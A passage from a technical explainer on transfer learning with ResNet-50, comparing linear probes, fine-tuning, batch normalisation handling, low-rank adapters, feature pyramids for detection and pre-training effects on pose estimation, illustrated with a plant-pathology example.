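The last row suggests that a good part of the gap comes from differences in how the two teams trained their classifiers. Mapping a standard ResNet-50's ImageNet predictions to breeds gives 71.2% on that dataset, without any training on it. A network that is better at ImageNet should do at least as well, so a linear classifier that reaches only 66.0% on its features has probably not finished learning. The newer features may well be worse when frozen, but these figures exaggerate the difference.

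The experiments with different losses suggest that the choice between the two checkpoints matters far less for fine-tuning. If the pathologist keeps the backbone frozen, the older, less accurate checkpoint is the safer default. She can also compare the two by training the same classifier on each checkpoint's features from her 2,000 photographs, as long as she lets the training finish and tunes the regularisation separately for each.

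## Frozen features and fine-tuning

The pathologist has to decide whether to keep the downloaded weights fixed or let training change them. CIFAR-10 is a convenient worked example because it has ten classes and 50,000 training images, and researchers have taken networks trained on it and tested them on closely related datasets.

### A linear probe step by step

The user enlarges each image to 224 by 224 pixels, runs it through the frozen ResNet-50 once and stores the 2,048 penultimate features. For CIFAR-10, the stored vectors take up about 400 megabytes. A head with ten outputs has 2,048 × 10 weights and ten constants, or 20,490 numbers to learn. The usual way to set them is regularised logistic regression, which means solving

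minimise over W and b: Σ_n [−s_{n,y} + log Σ_k exp(s_{n,k})] + λ‖W‖²,

where f_n holds the features of image n and s_{n,k} = w_k · f_n + b_k. The bracket is the softmax cross-entropy loss for that image. The last term penalises large weights, and λ controls how strongly. If λ is too small, the probe can overfit, and if it is too large, the probe ignores useful features.

This problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. The user only has to choose λ. In their comparison of 16 networks, Kornblith and colleagues tried 45 values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁵, kept the one that worked best on validation images, and refitted the probe on the training and validation images together.

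### Fine-tuning step by step

Fine-tuning starts from the same backbone and a new head, but training now adjusts the backbone's 23.5 million weights as well as the head's 20,490. Let θ stand for all of them. At each step, the program takes a batch of images, computes the gradient g of their average loss, and updates

u ← 0.9u + g + λθ,
θ ← θ − ηu.

Here u is a decaying sum of recent gradients, which smooths out differences between batches, and λθ pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The learning rate η usually falls towards zero during training.

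Kornblith and colleagues ran a close variant of this update for 20,000 steps, with 256 images per step. On CIFAR-10, this means each training image goes forwards and backwards through the network about 100 times, while a probe needs only one forward pass per image. They also tried 56 combinations of seven learning rates and eight values of λ for each dataset.

The learning rate matters most, because large steps can destroy the pre-trained weights. Kornblith and colleagues searched rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 for fine-tuning, and from 0.001 to 1 for training from scratch. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, where a rate of 0.1 failed and 0.02 worked. Networks that started from random weights generally did better with the larger rate.

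Users can also give each layer its own learning rate, and a rate of zero freezes the layer. The standard advice is to freeze the early stages, whose features are the most general. This saves time because the backward pass can stop at the earliest layer that needs updating.

With enough images, fine-tuning usually does better than the probe. It did so in 179 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset that Kornblith and colleagues tried, and the gain was substantial even on the smallest dataset, which had 2,040 photographs of flowers. When they cut the datasets down to between 47 and 800 images, the probe did as well or better. They chose the settings for these small samples with large validation sets, which a user with 100 photographs doesn't have. Their results therefore probably overstate how well fine-tuning would work for such a user, since it has more settings to choose. With 2,000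 photographs, the pathologist should expect fine-tuning to do better on new photographs of the same kind.

### What fine-tuning reuses

Neyshabur and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of pre-training comes from the features themselves. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet on four tasks, with 50,000 training images each. One task was to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. The other three were to recognize the same 345 kinds of object in photographs, in clip art and in quick line drawings. Pre-training improved accuracy and sped up training on all four, although X-rays and line drawings look very different from ImageNet photographs. On clip art, accuracy was 74.3% with pre-training and 57.9% when training from scratch.

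They then cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks preserve parts of objects, while one-pixel blocks destroy every edge and shape and leave only the collection of colours. If pre-training helped only through features for edges, textures and objects, its advantage should disappear as the blocks shrink. The relative advantage in accuracy did shrink on photographs and clip art, but not on line drawings. Networks trained from scratch learned much more slowly as the blocks got smaller, while pre-trained networks slowed down only a little.

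The researchers concluded that pre-trained weights also help with low-level statistics, meaning the distribution of pixel values. The benefit may instead come from the size of the trained weights, which lets signals and gradients pass through the network well. The effect could be smaller for a standard checkpoint, because this ResNet-50 had no batch normalisation, which normally keeps features at a steady scale.

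The researchers compared pairs of networks using CKA, a measure of similarity between layers, to see whether fine-tuned networks keep the same features. The table shows their results for chest X-rays.

| Pair of networks | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and original checkpoint | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
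| Two trained from scratch | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning changed stage 4 most, which fits the evidence that late features are the most specific to ImageNet. Two fine-tuned networks were also more similar to each other than to the checkpoint, so fine-tuning had apparently moved them in similar directions. The near-zero values for networks trained from scratch are puzzling, because CKA matched corresponding layers of independently trained networks almost perfectly when Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it. The order of the rows is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

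The networks' mistakes are weaker evidence of similarity. On clip art, there were 1,203 images that only one of two fine-tuned networks got right, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned networks also made fewer mistakes overall. Of the images that at least one network in a pair got wrong, the share that both got wrong was 72% for the fine-tuned pair and 77% for the pair trained from scratch.

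The clearest difference appeared when the researchers mixed the weights of two networks. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights after two training runs, they tested networks with weights

(1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

for values of α between 0 and 1. Mixing unrelated networks normally gives a useless one, because their channels don't correspond. Between two fine-tuned networks, accuracy never dropped, and some mixtures did slightly better than either original. Between two networks trained from scratch, it fell clearly, even when both runs had started from the same random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues describe the fine-tuned networks as lying in one basin, a region of weights in which the loss stays low. A shared starting point is evidently not enough to keep two runs in the same basin, but a shared pre-trained one is.

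Networks fine-tuned on different tasks also shared a basin. Mixing the weights of a network fine-tuned on photographs with those of one fine-tuned on clip art caused no drop in accuracy, and accuracy rose when the mix was near even. The pathologist could therefore fine-tune the same checkpoint several times and try averaging the weights into one network, which would take no more compute to run than a single copy.

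Fine-tuning can benefit from a network whose pre-training is unfinished. Accuracy on line drawings improved little with checkpoints from after the tenth pass through ImageNet, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth. ImageNet accuracy jumped when the researchers lowered the learning rate at the thirtieth pass, but checkpoints from just before and just after the jump were about equally useful for fine-tuning.

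### How a random head damages good features

Fine-tuning may lose useful features even when the model stays in the same basin. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that starting with a randomly initialized head causes fine-tuning to damage good features, and that the harm appears on images unlike the training images.

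Suppose, for example, that the severity of a leaf disease is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is the amount of brown spotting and x₂ the amount of yellowing. The backbone computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the head multiplies it by a number v. The feature is perfect, because v = 2 gives the right severity for every leaf. But the leaves in the training set all have brown spots and no yellowing, so x₂ is always 0 in training.

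A linear probe can change only v. To fit the spotted leaves, it has to reach v = 2, which is also correct for yellow leaves.

Fine-tuning that starts from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts, so training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. b₂ never changes, because the training leaves give it no signal. The network now predicts the correct severity for spotted leaves, but for a leaf with x₂ = 1 and no spots it predicts 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping earlier wouldn't help, because v is below 1.25 until the end. If v had started at 2, there would have been no error to correct and b₁ would have stayed at 1.

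Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two linear layers. The gradient changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. If the pre-trained features are perfect, the head starts at random, and the new data contain directions absent from the training data, fine-tuning has some error on the new data throughout training, while the probe ends with none. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on data like the training data because, unlike the probe, it can correct them.

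Their remedy is to fit a linear probe first, use it as the starting head, and then fine-tune the whole network. Wang and colleagues trained their apple-leaf networks in a similar order. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, and STL has larger photographs from another source, covering mostly the same classes. All networks in the first three columns trained only on CIFAR-10.

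| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | STL | Average, 6 familiar test sets | Average, 10 shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.8 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.3 | 92.3 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 97.5 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning was 5.5 points more accurate than a linear probe on CIFAR-10 but 2.7 points less accurate on STL. Training the head before fine-tuning the whole network removed this trade-off and beat ordinary fine-tuning on all ten shifted test sets.

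The averages make the harm from fine-tuning look more uniform than it was. The results on four of the shifted test sets came from a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50. On the other six, the probe led by 24.2 points when the networks were trained on sketches and tested on other kinds of picture, and by 2.5 to 4.6 points on four others, but it did worse than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.1. In the sketch experiment, fine-tuning also did worse than the probe on new sketches, so something besides distortion probably went wrong there. All these ResNet-50s were pre-trained without class labels, so the figures may differ for the standard checkpoint.

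The researchers also tested the explanation. Using the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate raised fine-tuning's average to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe. In a task with 17 kinds of animal, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar images will move more, but in the linear model the features in new directions don't move at all. Training the head first cut both movements to about a twentieth. This supports the remedy more strongly than the exact mechanism.

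The argument also requires good features. With an older self-supervised checkpoint, about ten points worse on ImageNet, fine-tuning beat the probe by 71% to 66% on shifted images of the same animals. The pathologist can't know in advance how good her features are for leaves in a field, but fitting the head first takes very little compute, so she has little reason to skip it.

### Tuning only some blocks

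Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that tuning early layers and freezing late ones can work better than the reverse. Freezing early layers and tuning late ones is still a sensible default if the late features are the ones that no longer fit. Unlike in Kumar's setting, the network has already learned the task on one kind of image, and the user has a few labelled images of a new kind. Lee, Chen and colleagues tuned one block of layers at a time (in ResNet-50, a block is a whole stage) and compared tuning the best block with tuning the whole network.

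| Change in the data | Block that worked best | Accuracy, all layers (%) | Accuracy, best block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | First | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| Corrupted ImageNet images | First | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| New subtypes of 30 classes | Middle | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with the labels reversed | Last layer | 85.9 | 93.8 |

Noise or blur changes an image's pixels but not the object it shows, so only the network's early layers need to change. Reversing the labels, so that class 0 becomes class 9, leaves the features correct and requires only a new head. Tuning the last layer also worked best when the network had relied on a misleading cue.

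In a more controlled test, Lee and colleagues damaged a trained 26-layer ResNet by adding noise to the weights of one block. When they damaged the first block, tuning only that block gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for tuning the whole network and 33.7% for tuning only the head. When they damaged a later part, tuning the whole network came within about one percentage point of tuning only the damaged part. Choosing the right block therefore matters most when the damage is near the input.

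On real data the gains were mostly small, and they shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Finding the best block also takes one training run per block. A method that needs only one run sets each layer's learning rate in proportion to ‖g‖/‖θ‖, the size of its gradient relative to that of its weights. It did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all seven main tasks. Gradually unfreezing layers from last to first, another popular method, did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on all seven.

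Kumar and Lee found that changing more weights than necessary can erase useful knowledge, but their results support freezing different layers. If the pathologist's classifier works on laboratory photographs but fails on those from a cheap phone, the first stage is a good candidate for tuning. If it fails on a new apple variety, a later stage is more likely to need tuning. Tuning only the first stage saves less computation than tuning only the last, because gradients must still pass back through the whole network.

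### Batch normalisation in a borrowed network

Freezing a ResNet's weights doesn't freeze everything in it. In each batch normalisation layer, every channel's learned multiplier γ and offset β stay fixed, but its stored mean and variance can still change. While the layer is in training mode, the program updates the stored mean with every batch by the rule

μ_stored ← mμ_stored + (1 − m)μ_batch,

where m is slightly below 1, and it updates the variance in a similar way. No gradient is involved, so turning off gradients doesn't stop these averages from changing. To extract truly frozen features, the user also has to switch the layers to evaluation mode. Otherwise a leaf's features depend on which other leaves are in its batch.

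During fine-tuning, the averages stored by batch normalization can lag behind the new data. With a momentum m of 0.99, the ImageNet values still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps. Kornblith and colleagues therefore lowered m on small datasets, to as little as 0.9.

Small batches cause a different problem, because a mean over a few images is unreliable. In *Group Normalization*, Wu and He (2018) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different numbers of images per processor. With batch normalisation, error was 23.6% with 32 images, 27.3% with four and 34.7% with two. They proposed group normalisation, usually with 32 groups of channels. Because it computes its averages within one image, error stayed between 24.0% and 24.2% at every batch size.

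Much of the damage from small batches occurs because batch normalization uses each batch's own statistics in training but stored averages in use. In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) recomputed the stored averages of a ResNet-50 trained with two images per batch, using 10,000 images. Error fell from 35.5% to 32.0% with the weights unchanged. In another experiment with batches of two, they trained with fixed averages for the last 20 of 100 passes through the data, and error fell to 25.2%.

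Fixed averages are also the usual remedy in fine-tuning. The layer then only scales and shifts each channel by constants, so its output no longer depends on the batch size. For object detectors, which often train on one or two large images per processor, Wu and He found that leaving batch normalisation active lowered average precision by about six points. Group normalisation in the backbone scored half a point higher than frozen batch normalisation. But users can't just swap the layers in a downloaded model, because its other weights were trained with batch normalisation, so they need a checkpoint pre-trained with group normalisation.

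The stored averages can also be wrong because the images have changed. Wu and Johnson recomputed them from 1,000 corrupted images, without labels, and tested the network on other images with the same corruption.

| Test images | Error with ImageNet averages (%) | Error with recomputed averages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered contrast | 40.8 | 33.1 |
| Added noise | 64.4 | 52.5 |
| JPEG compression | 40.4 | 36.7 |

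The correction works only for the images it was made for. When the network used averages from the altered-contrast images, its error on normal photographs rose from 23.4% to 39.7%.

When the classes change as well as the images, recomputing the averages may lower accuracy. In *K for the Price of 1* (2018), researchers trained a new head on the pre-trained backbone of MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. Recomputing the averages lowered accuracy on aircraft from 43.3% to 38.3% and on cars from 51.4% to 43.6%, but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 45.0% to 57.2%. Perhaps CIFAR-100 gained because its tiny images differ most from ImageNet photographs. When the researchers also trained γ and β, accuracy rose to 65.6% on aircraft, 75.9% on cars and 74.9% on CIFAR-100.

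Some methods update the averages while the network is in use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes replacing the stored values with those of the current batch, which is often 200 images for the corrupted CIFAR sets. This works less well when a batch mixes several kinds of shift. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that larger batches help a ResNet-50 with mixed corruptions, but that the network is still less accurate than when it adapts to each corruption separately. Fixed averages are safer for the pathologist's program, which might receive one photograph at a time from many different phones.

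### Adapting the backbone with few trained weights

ResNet-50 has 53,120 γ and β values, about 0.2% of the backbone. Training only these and the head would let a user store a new ten-class task in about 74,000 numbers instead of 23.5 million. The MobileNetV2 results suggest that training so few weights can be effective, but more recent evidence is less encouraging. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) tested networks that approximate solutions to physical equations. Tuning only the normalisation weights and the head was no better than training from scratch. On one task, this method gave an error of 0.0566, compared with 0.0387 for full fine-tuning. Adding small trainable convolutional modules to the frozen network, equal to 5% of its weights, gave an error of 0.0412 on the same task.

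LoRA, a method that became popular for transformers, instead learns a small correction to each weight matrix. It replaces a frozen matrix W₀ of size M × N with W₀ + BA, where B is M × r, A is r × N, and the rank r is small. This takes r(M + N) trained weights instead of MN. A 3×3 convolution has a four-dimensional array of weights, so *LoRA-Edge* (2025) describes an extension that first flattens the array into a matrix and typically trains

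rk²(C_out + C_in)

weights, where k is the filter width and C_in and C_out are the numbers of input and output channels. A 3×3 layer in ResNet-50's last stage has 2,359,296 weights. With r = 4, its correction has 36,864, or 1.6% as many.

*LoCA* (2026) argues that flattening entangles a filter's spatial pattern with the mixing of channels, and that separate modules, such as those in the physics experiment, add computation every time the network runs. The 1×1 layers avoid the flattening problem because their weights already form a matrix. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes using LoRA on only these layers in ConvNeXt. In ResNet-50, the 1×1 layers hold about half of the backbone's weights.

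LoRA failed in the only one of these studies that tested it directly on ResNets. *LoRAX* (2025) describes adding LoRA to ResNets with 34, 50 and 152 layers, either in all convolutions or only in the last block, to learn a series of tasks about synthetic images. Across nine test settings, the networks either forgot earlier tasks or didn't consistently find useful features, so the paper reports full results only for a transformer-based network. Learning tasks in sequence is harder than adapting to one, so LoRA may still work on ResNets for a single target task.

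Training few weights doesn't necessarily save much memory either. To compute the gradient for a layer's weights, the program has to keep the layer's input until the backward pass. For 64 photographs, a single stage-1 feature map in ResNet-50 takes about 205 megabytes, while all the weights in that stage take less than one. *MemFLoRA* (2026) notes that ordinary LoRA still stores these inputs at full width, and proposes adapters that store only r channels. For a 256-channel input and r = 4, that would be 1/64 as many values. Someone who runs out of memory during fine-tuning can also use smaller batches, provided they freeze the batch normalisation averages.

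## Using intermediate feature maps for detection, segmentation and robot control

The pathologist may also want to locate the spots on a leaf, for instance to count them. Average pooling discards their positions, so tasks that depend on location use the feature maps that come before the pooling, usually from all four stages.

In object detection, the network draws a box around each object and names its class. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and instance segmentation outlines each object separately. In pose estimation, the network locates particular points, such as an animal's knees. Robot control also depends on location, because an arm has to reach for objects.

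### A feature pyramid step by step

No single stage suits all objects. Stage 4 is the best at telling kinds of object apart but has the coarsest positions, while stage 1 has the finest positions but mostly simple patterns. One solution is to run the backbone on copies of the photograph at several sizes, which is slow. *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár and colleagues, 2016) proposed a faster one, which adds information from the late stages to the detailed maps of the early ones. Most earlier detectors used only a network's last map. The survey *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) describes the feature pyramid as a basic building block of many later detectors.

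Suppose the photograph is 800 pixels high and 1,024 wide. ResNet-50 can process it although it trained on smaller images, because its filters slide over an image of any size. The pyramid then takes these steps:

1. A 1×1 convolution reduces the stage 4 output from 2,048 channels to 256.
2. The network doubles the height and width of this map by copying each value into a 2×2 square.
3. Another 1×1 convolution reduces the stage 3 output to 256 channels, and the network adds the two maps position by position.
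4. The network repeats the doubling and adding with stage 2 and then with stage 1.
5. A 3×3 convolution on each of the four resulting maps reduces the artefacts that copying leaves behind.

The new layers have about 3.3 million weights, which start from random values. The table gives the sizes for the example photograph. Lin and colleagues number the levels from 2.

| Pyramid level | Made from | Backbone output | Pyramid output | Pixels between positions | Basic box size |
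|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stage 1 and later | 200 × 256 × 256 | 200 × 256 × 256 | 4 | 32 × 32 |
| 3 | Stage 2 and later | 100 × 128 × 512 | 100 × 128 × 256 | 8 | 64 × 64 |
| 4 | Stages 3 and 4 | 50 × 64 × 1,024 | 50 × 64 × 256 | 16 | 128 × 128 |
| 5 | Stage 4 | 25 × 32 × 2,048 | 25 × 32 × 256 | 32 | 256 × 256 |
| 6 | Every second position of level 5 | – | 13 × 16 × 256 | 64 | 512 × 512 |

The last column matters for Faster R-CNN, the detector that Lin and colleagues used. It begins by considering three boxes at every position, one square, one wide and one tall, all with the area in the table. For this photograph that makes about 205,000 boxes. A small head scores how likely each box is to contain an object and adjusts its edges, and the detector keeps the best 1,000 as proposals. For each proposal, it then cuts the matching area out of one pyramid level, reduces it to a 7×7 grid, and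 passes the grid to a second head that names the object and corrects the box again. For a proposal of width w and height h, the level is

k = ⌊4 + log₂(√(wh) / 224)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A diseased spot of 60 by 60 pixels goes to level 2, which has the detail of stage 1. A leaf of 500 by 500 pixels goes to level 5, which comes from stage 4 alone.

Segmentation networks can use the same maps. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) describe a network that enlarges all its pyramid levels to the resolution of level 2 and adds them. A few more convolutions then score 21 classes at every position. For instance segmentation, the detector Mask R-CNN has an additional head that predicts an outline inside each box.

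### What the parts of the pyramid contribute

The usual measure of a detector is average precision (AP), which is higher when the detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is above a threshold. If a detector draws a 100 × 100 box 20 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 8,000 pixels and the total area is 12,000, so the ratio is 0.67 and the box is correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. COCO's main score averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and runs from 0 to 100.

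Lin and colleagues removed parts of the pyramid in turn, using ResNet-50 and giving every version the same proposals.

| Feature maps | AP | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 only | 31.9 | 15.7 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| Stage 4 only | 28.8 | 11.9 | 32.4 | 43.4 |
| All stages, nothing added from later ones | 24.9 | 10.9 | 24.4 | 38.5 |
| Enlarged stage 4, nothing added from earlier ones | 31.3 | 13.3 | 35.2 | 45.3 |
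| Level 2 of the full pyramid only | 33.4 | 17.3 | 37.3 | 45.6 |
| Full pyramid | 33.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 45.8 |

The pyramid scored 2.1 points higher than stage 3 alone on small objects and almost no higher on large ones. The gain on small objects was larger at the proposal stage, where the average share of them that 1,000 proposals covered rose from 32.0% to 44.9%.

Using all four stages without the additions was worse than using stage 3 alone. As with linear probes on early layers, a simple head can't identify objects from early-stage features. Level 2 alone did nearly as well as the full pyramid, so a single detailed map may be enough once it includes information from the late stages. However, the proposals in that test came from the full pyramid.

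### What the VGG comparison measured

The best-known evidence that ResNet features suit detection predates the feature pyramid. When He and colleagues replaced VGG-16 with ResNet-101 in Faster R-CNN, AP on COCO rose from 21.2 to 27.2, and they credited the gain to the learned representations alone. At a single IoU threshold of 0.5, AP rose from 41.5 to 48.4.

VGG-16 and ResNet-101 differ in depth and design as well as in their weights, and replacing one with the other also changed the part of the detector that classifies proposals. VGG-16 ends in large fully connected layers, which Faster R-CNN applies to each proposal. ResNet-101 has no such layers, so He and colleagues used its stage 4 instead. The part that computes the shared feature maps grew from 13 convolutional layers to 91.

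A detector's settings can also matter as much as its backbone. Before adding the pyramid, Lin and colleagues rebuilt the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN and raised AP from 26.3 to 31.6. They attributed the gain to larger images, more proposals, more training boxes per image and an extra box size. These settings don't explain the VGG result, because He and colleagues kept such settings the same for both backbones, but the gap might have been different with other settings.

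### Training detectors from scratch

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested how much the ImageNet weights contribute by training Mask R-CNN with a feature pyramid both from those weights and from scratch. A detector trained from scratch has no pre-trained batch normalisation averages to keep fixed, so they used group normalisation in both versions. They also trained for longer than usual. The table shows AP on COCO after different numbers of training steps, with 16 images per step.

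| Backbone and starting weights | 180,000 | 270,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-101, random | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

The pre-trained networks led by about 3.5 points after 180,000 steps, a common length for fine-tuning. The networks trained from scratch had caught up after 540,000 steps, and their final leads of 0.2 and 0.5 points are too small to mean much.

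Training a detector from scratch for 540,000 steps covers about 9 trillion pixels, because detectors train on large images. Pre-training on ImageNet for 100 passes and then fine-tuning for 180,000 steps covers roughly the same number. But someone who downloads a pre-trained checkpoint only has to fine-tune it, so for that person training from scratch takes three times as long.

Pre-training helped least where precise locations mattered most. At the strict overlap threshold of 0.75, networks trained from scratch scored 1.0 point higher than pre-trained ones with ResNet-50 and 0.8 higher with ResNet-101. In finding points on the human body, training from scratch with no extra steps gave 65.6 AP, compared with 65.5 for pre-training. This makes sense if learning to name the main object in a photograph teaches a network little about exact positions.

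These results weaken the claim about VGG-16 and ResNet-101. A ResNet-101 detector can reach its full accuracy without ImageNet weights, so the architecture may account for much of its advantage over VGG-16. VGG-16 also scored about the same with pre-training (35.6 AP) as without it (35.2 AP). Both figures are far above the 21.2 in the original comparison, probably because of longer training, more varied image sizes and more training images. The pre-trained features may have mattered more in 2015, when detectors were trained for less time.

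### How much data makes pre-training unnecessary

COCO has 118,000 training images, far more than most users can label, so He, Girshick and Dollár repeated the ResNet-50 comparison with fewer images. For these smaller sets, they chose training settings that suited the pre-trained network and used them for both networks.

| COCO training images | AP with ImageNet weights | AP from scratch |
|---|---|---|
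| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Pre-training stopped making a difference somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, tuning the settings for the network trained from scratch raised its AP only to 5.4, so its settings weren't the main problem.

On PASCAL VOC, however, pre-trained models still scored higher with 15,000 images, at 82.7 against 77.6. The researchers suspected this was because VOC has fewer classes and fewer labelled objects per image, about 2.3 compared with 7 in COCO. The results are more consistent when the datasets are measured in objects instead of images. The 3,500 COCO images contain about 25,000 objects, the VOC images about 35,000 and the 10,000 COCO images about 70,000. With 2,000 photographs, the pathologist probably has far too little data to do without a checkpoint,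 unless she labels dozens of spots on each leaf.

Zoph and colleagues found that whether pre-training helps also depends on augmentation. Their main experiments used EfficientNet-B7, a larger convolutional network, and trained every version until it stopped improving. With simple flips and crops on all of COCO, ImageNet weights raised AP by 0.3 points. With the strongest augmentation, which also changed colours and varied the size of objects widely, ImageNet weights lowered AP by 1.0 point. For ResNet-50, they lowered AP by 0.7 points, from 41.1 to 40.4, and a checkpoint trained without labels lowered it by the same amount.

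They compared pre-training with self-training, another way to use ImageNet images. A detector trained on COCO first draws boxes on the ImageNet images, and only boxes with fairly high confidence scores are kept. A second detector then trains on both the COCO and ImageNet images, without using the ImageNet labels. The table gives AP with the strongest augmentation.

| Share of COCO used | From scratch | ImageNet weights | From scratch, with self-training | ImageNet weights, with self-training |
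|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 41.4 | 40.5 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 |

Self-training helped in every case, even where pre-training did harm. With little data, the two worked best together.

With a fifth of COCO, about 24,000 images, pre-training still added 2.6 points, whereas it had made no difference to the ResNet-50 detector with 10,000 images. The two studies used different networks, detectors and augmentation, so it isn't clear which of these changed the number of images at which pre-training stops helping. A user can't assume that number is the same for every backbone.

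Zoph and colleagues suspect that pre-training can hurt because good features for ImageNet may discard the positions that a detector needs. To test this, they trained one network on ImageNet classification and COCO detection at the same time, starting from random weights. With a fifth of COCO it reached 33.6, about the same as with pre-training, so training on both tasks together made a separate pre-training stage unnecessary. They didn't report this test on all of COCO, where pre-training hurt, so it isn't strong evidence for their explanation.

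Pre-trained checkpoints still help substantially on small datasets. Zoph and colleagues tested semantic segmentation on PASCAL VOC, with about 1,500 training images, and measured the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes. Mean overlap was 41.5% without pre-training and at least 85% with a good checkpoint. Starting from a checkpoint also made training 1.3 to 8 times as fast.

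### Finding body parts on unfamiliar animals

COCO's test images come from the same collection as its training images, so none of these experiments tested detectors on less familiar images. Mathis, Biasi and colleagues (2019) ran such a test with horses in *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation*. An expert marked 22 body parts in 8,114 video frames of 30 racehorses. The researchers trained networks on ten of the horses, then tested them on other frames of the same ten and on the remaining twenty.

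They used DeepLabCut, a program that biologists use to track animals. Its backbone keeps a feature map with positions 16 pixels apart, and further layers turn this into a finer map for each body part, which has its highest values where the part seems to be. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 30% of the horse's nose-to-eye distance from the true point, a margin of about 9 centimetres. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the 13 pre-trained backbones.

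| Backbone | Same horses | New horses |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (smallest version) | 95.2 | 63.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.8 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 99.9 | 84.3 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 99.9 | 88.4 |

ResNet-50 located almost all the points correctly on horses it had trained on but missed nearly a fifth of them on new horses. Backbones with higher ImageNet accuracy did better, and the differences between backbones were much larger on new horses.

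The researchers also trained networks from scratch for six times as many steps. With about 1,470 labelled frames, these networks nearly matched the pre-trained ones on familiar horses, much as detectors trained from scratch had on COCO. On new horses, the ResNets and EfficientNets trained from scratch still had roughly twice the error of the pre-trained ones, even though the researchers had chosen the training schedules by performance on new horses to give training from scratch its best chance. Only the small MobileNets generalised about as well without pre-training.

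This may be another effect of scarce data, because ten horses are a small sample even if they appear in many frames. Whatever the cause, the pathologist has a reason to keep the checkpoint if her photographs come from a few orchards and she wants to use the program in others. A test on leaves from the same orchards wouldn't reveal the difference.

More recent work on animal pose often uses vision transformers, though ResNet-50 is still competitive. In *An Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Data-Efficient Multi-View Animal Pose Estimation*, Aharon, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four pre-trained transformers with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on animal poses. The transformers were more accurate on mice and chickadees but not on flies. One of them had about as many weights as ResNet-50, so size alone doesn't explain the gains. However, the models were pre-trained in different ways, so the comparison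 doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

A laboratory can also adapt a transformer to its own video. In *Animal behavioral analysis and neural encoding with transformer-based self-supervised pretraining*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) start from ImageNet weights and continue training on unlabelled video from one experiment. They report more accurate pose estimates for the same number of labelled frames, but the extra training takes about 25 hours on eight graphics processors.

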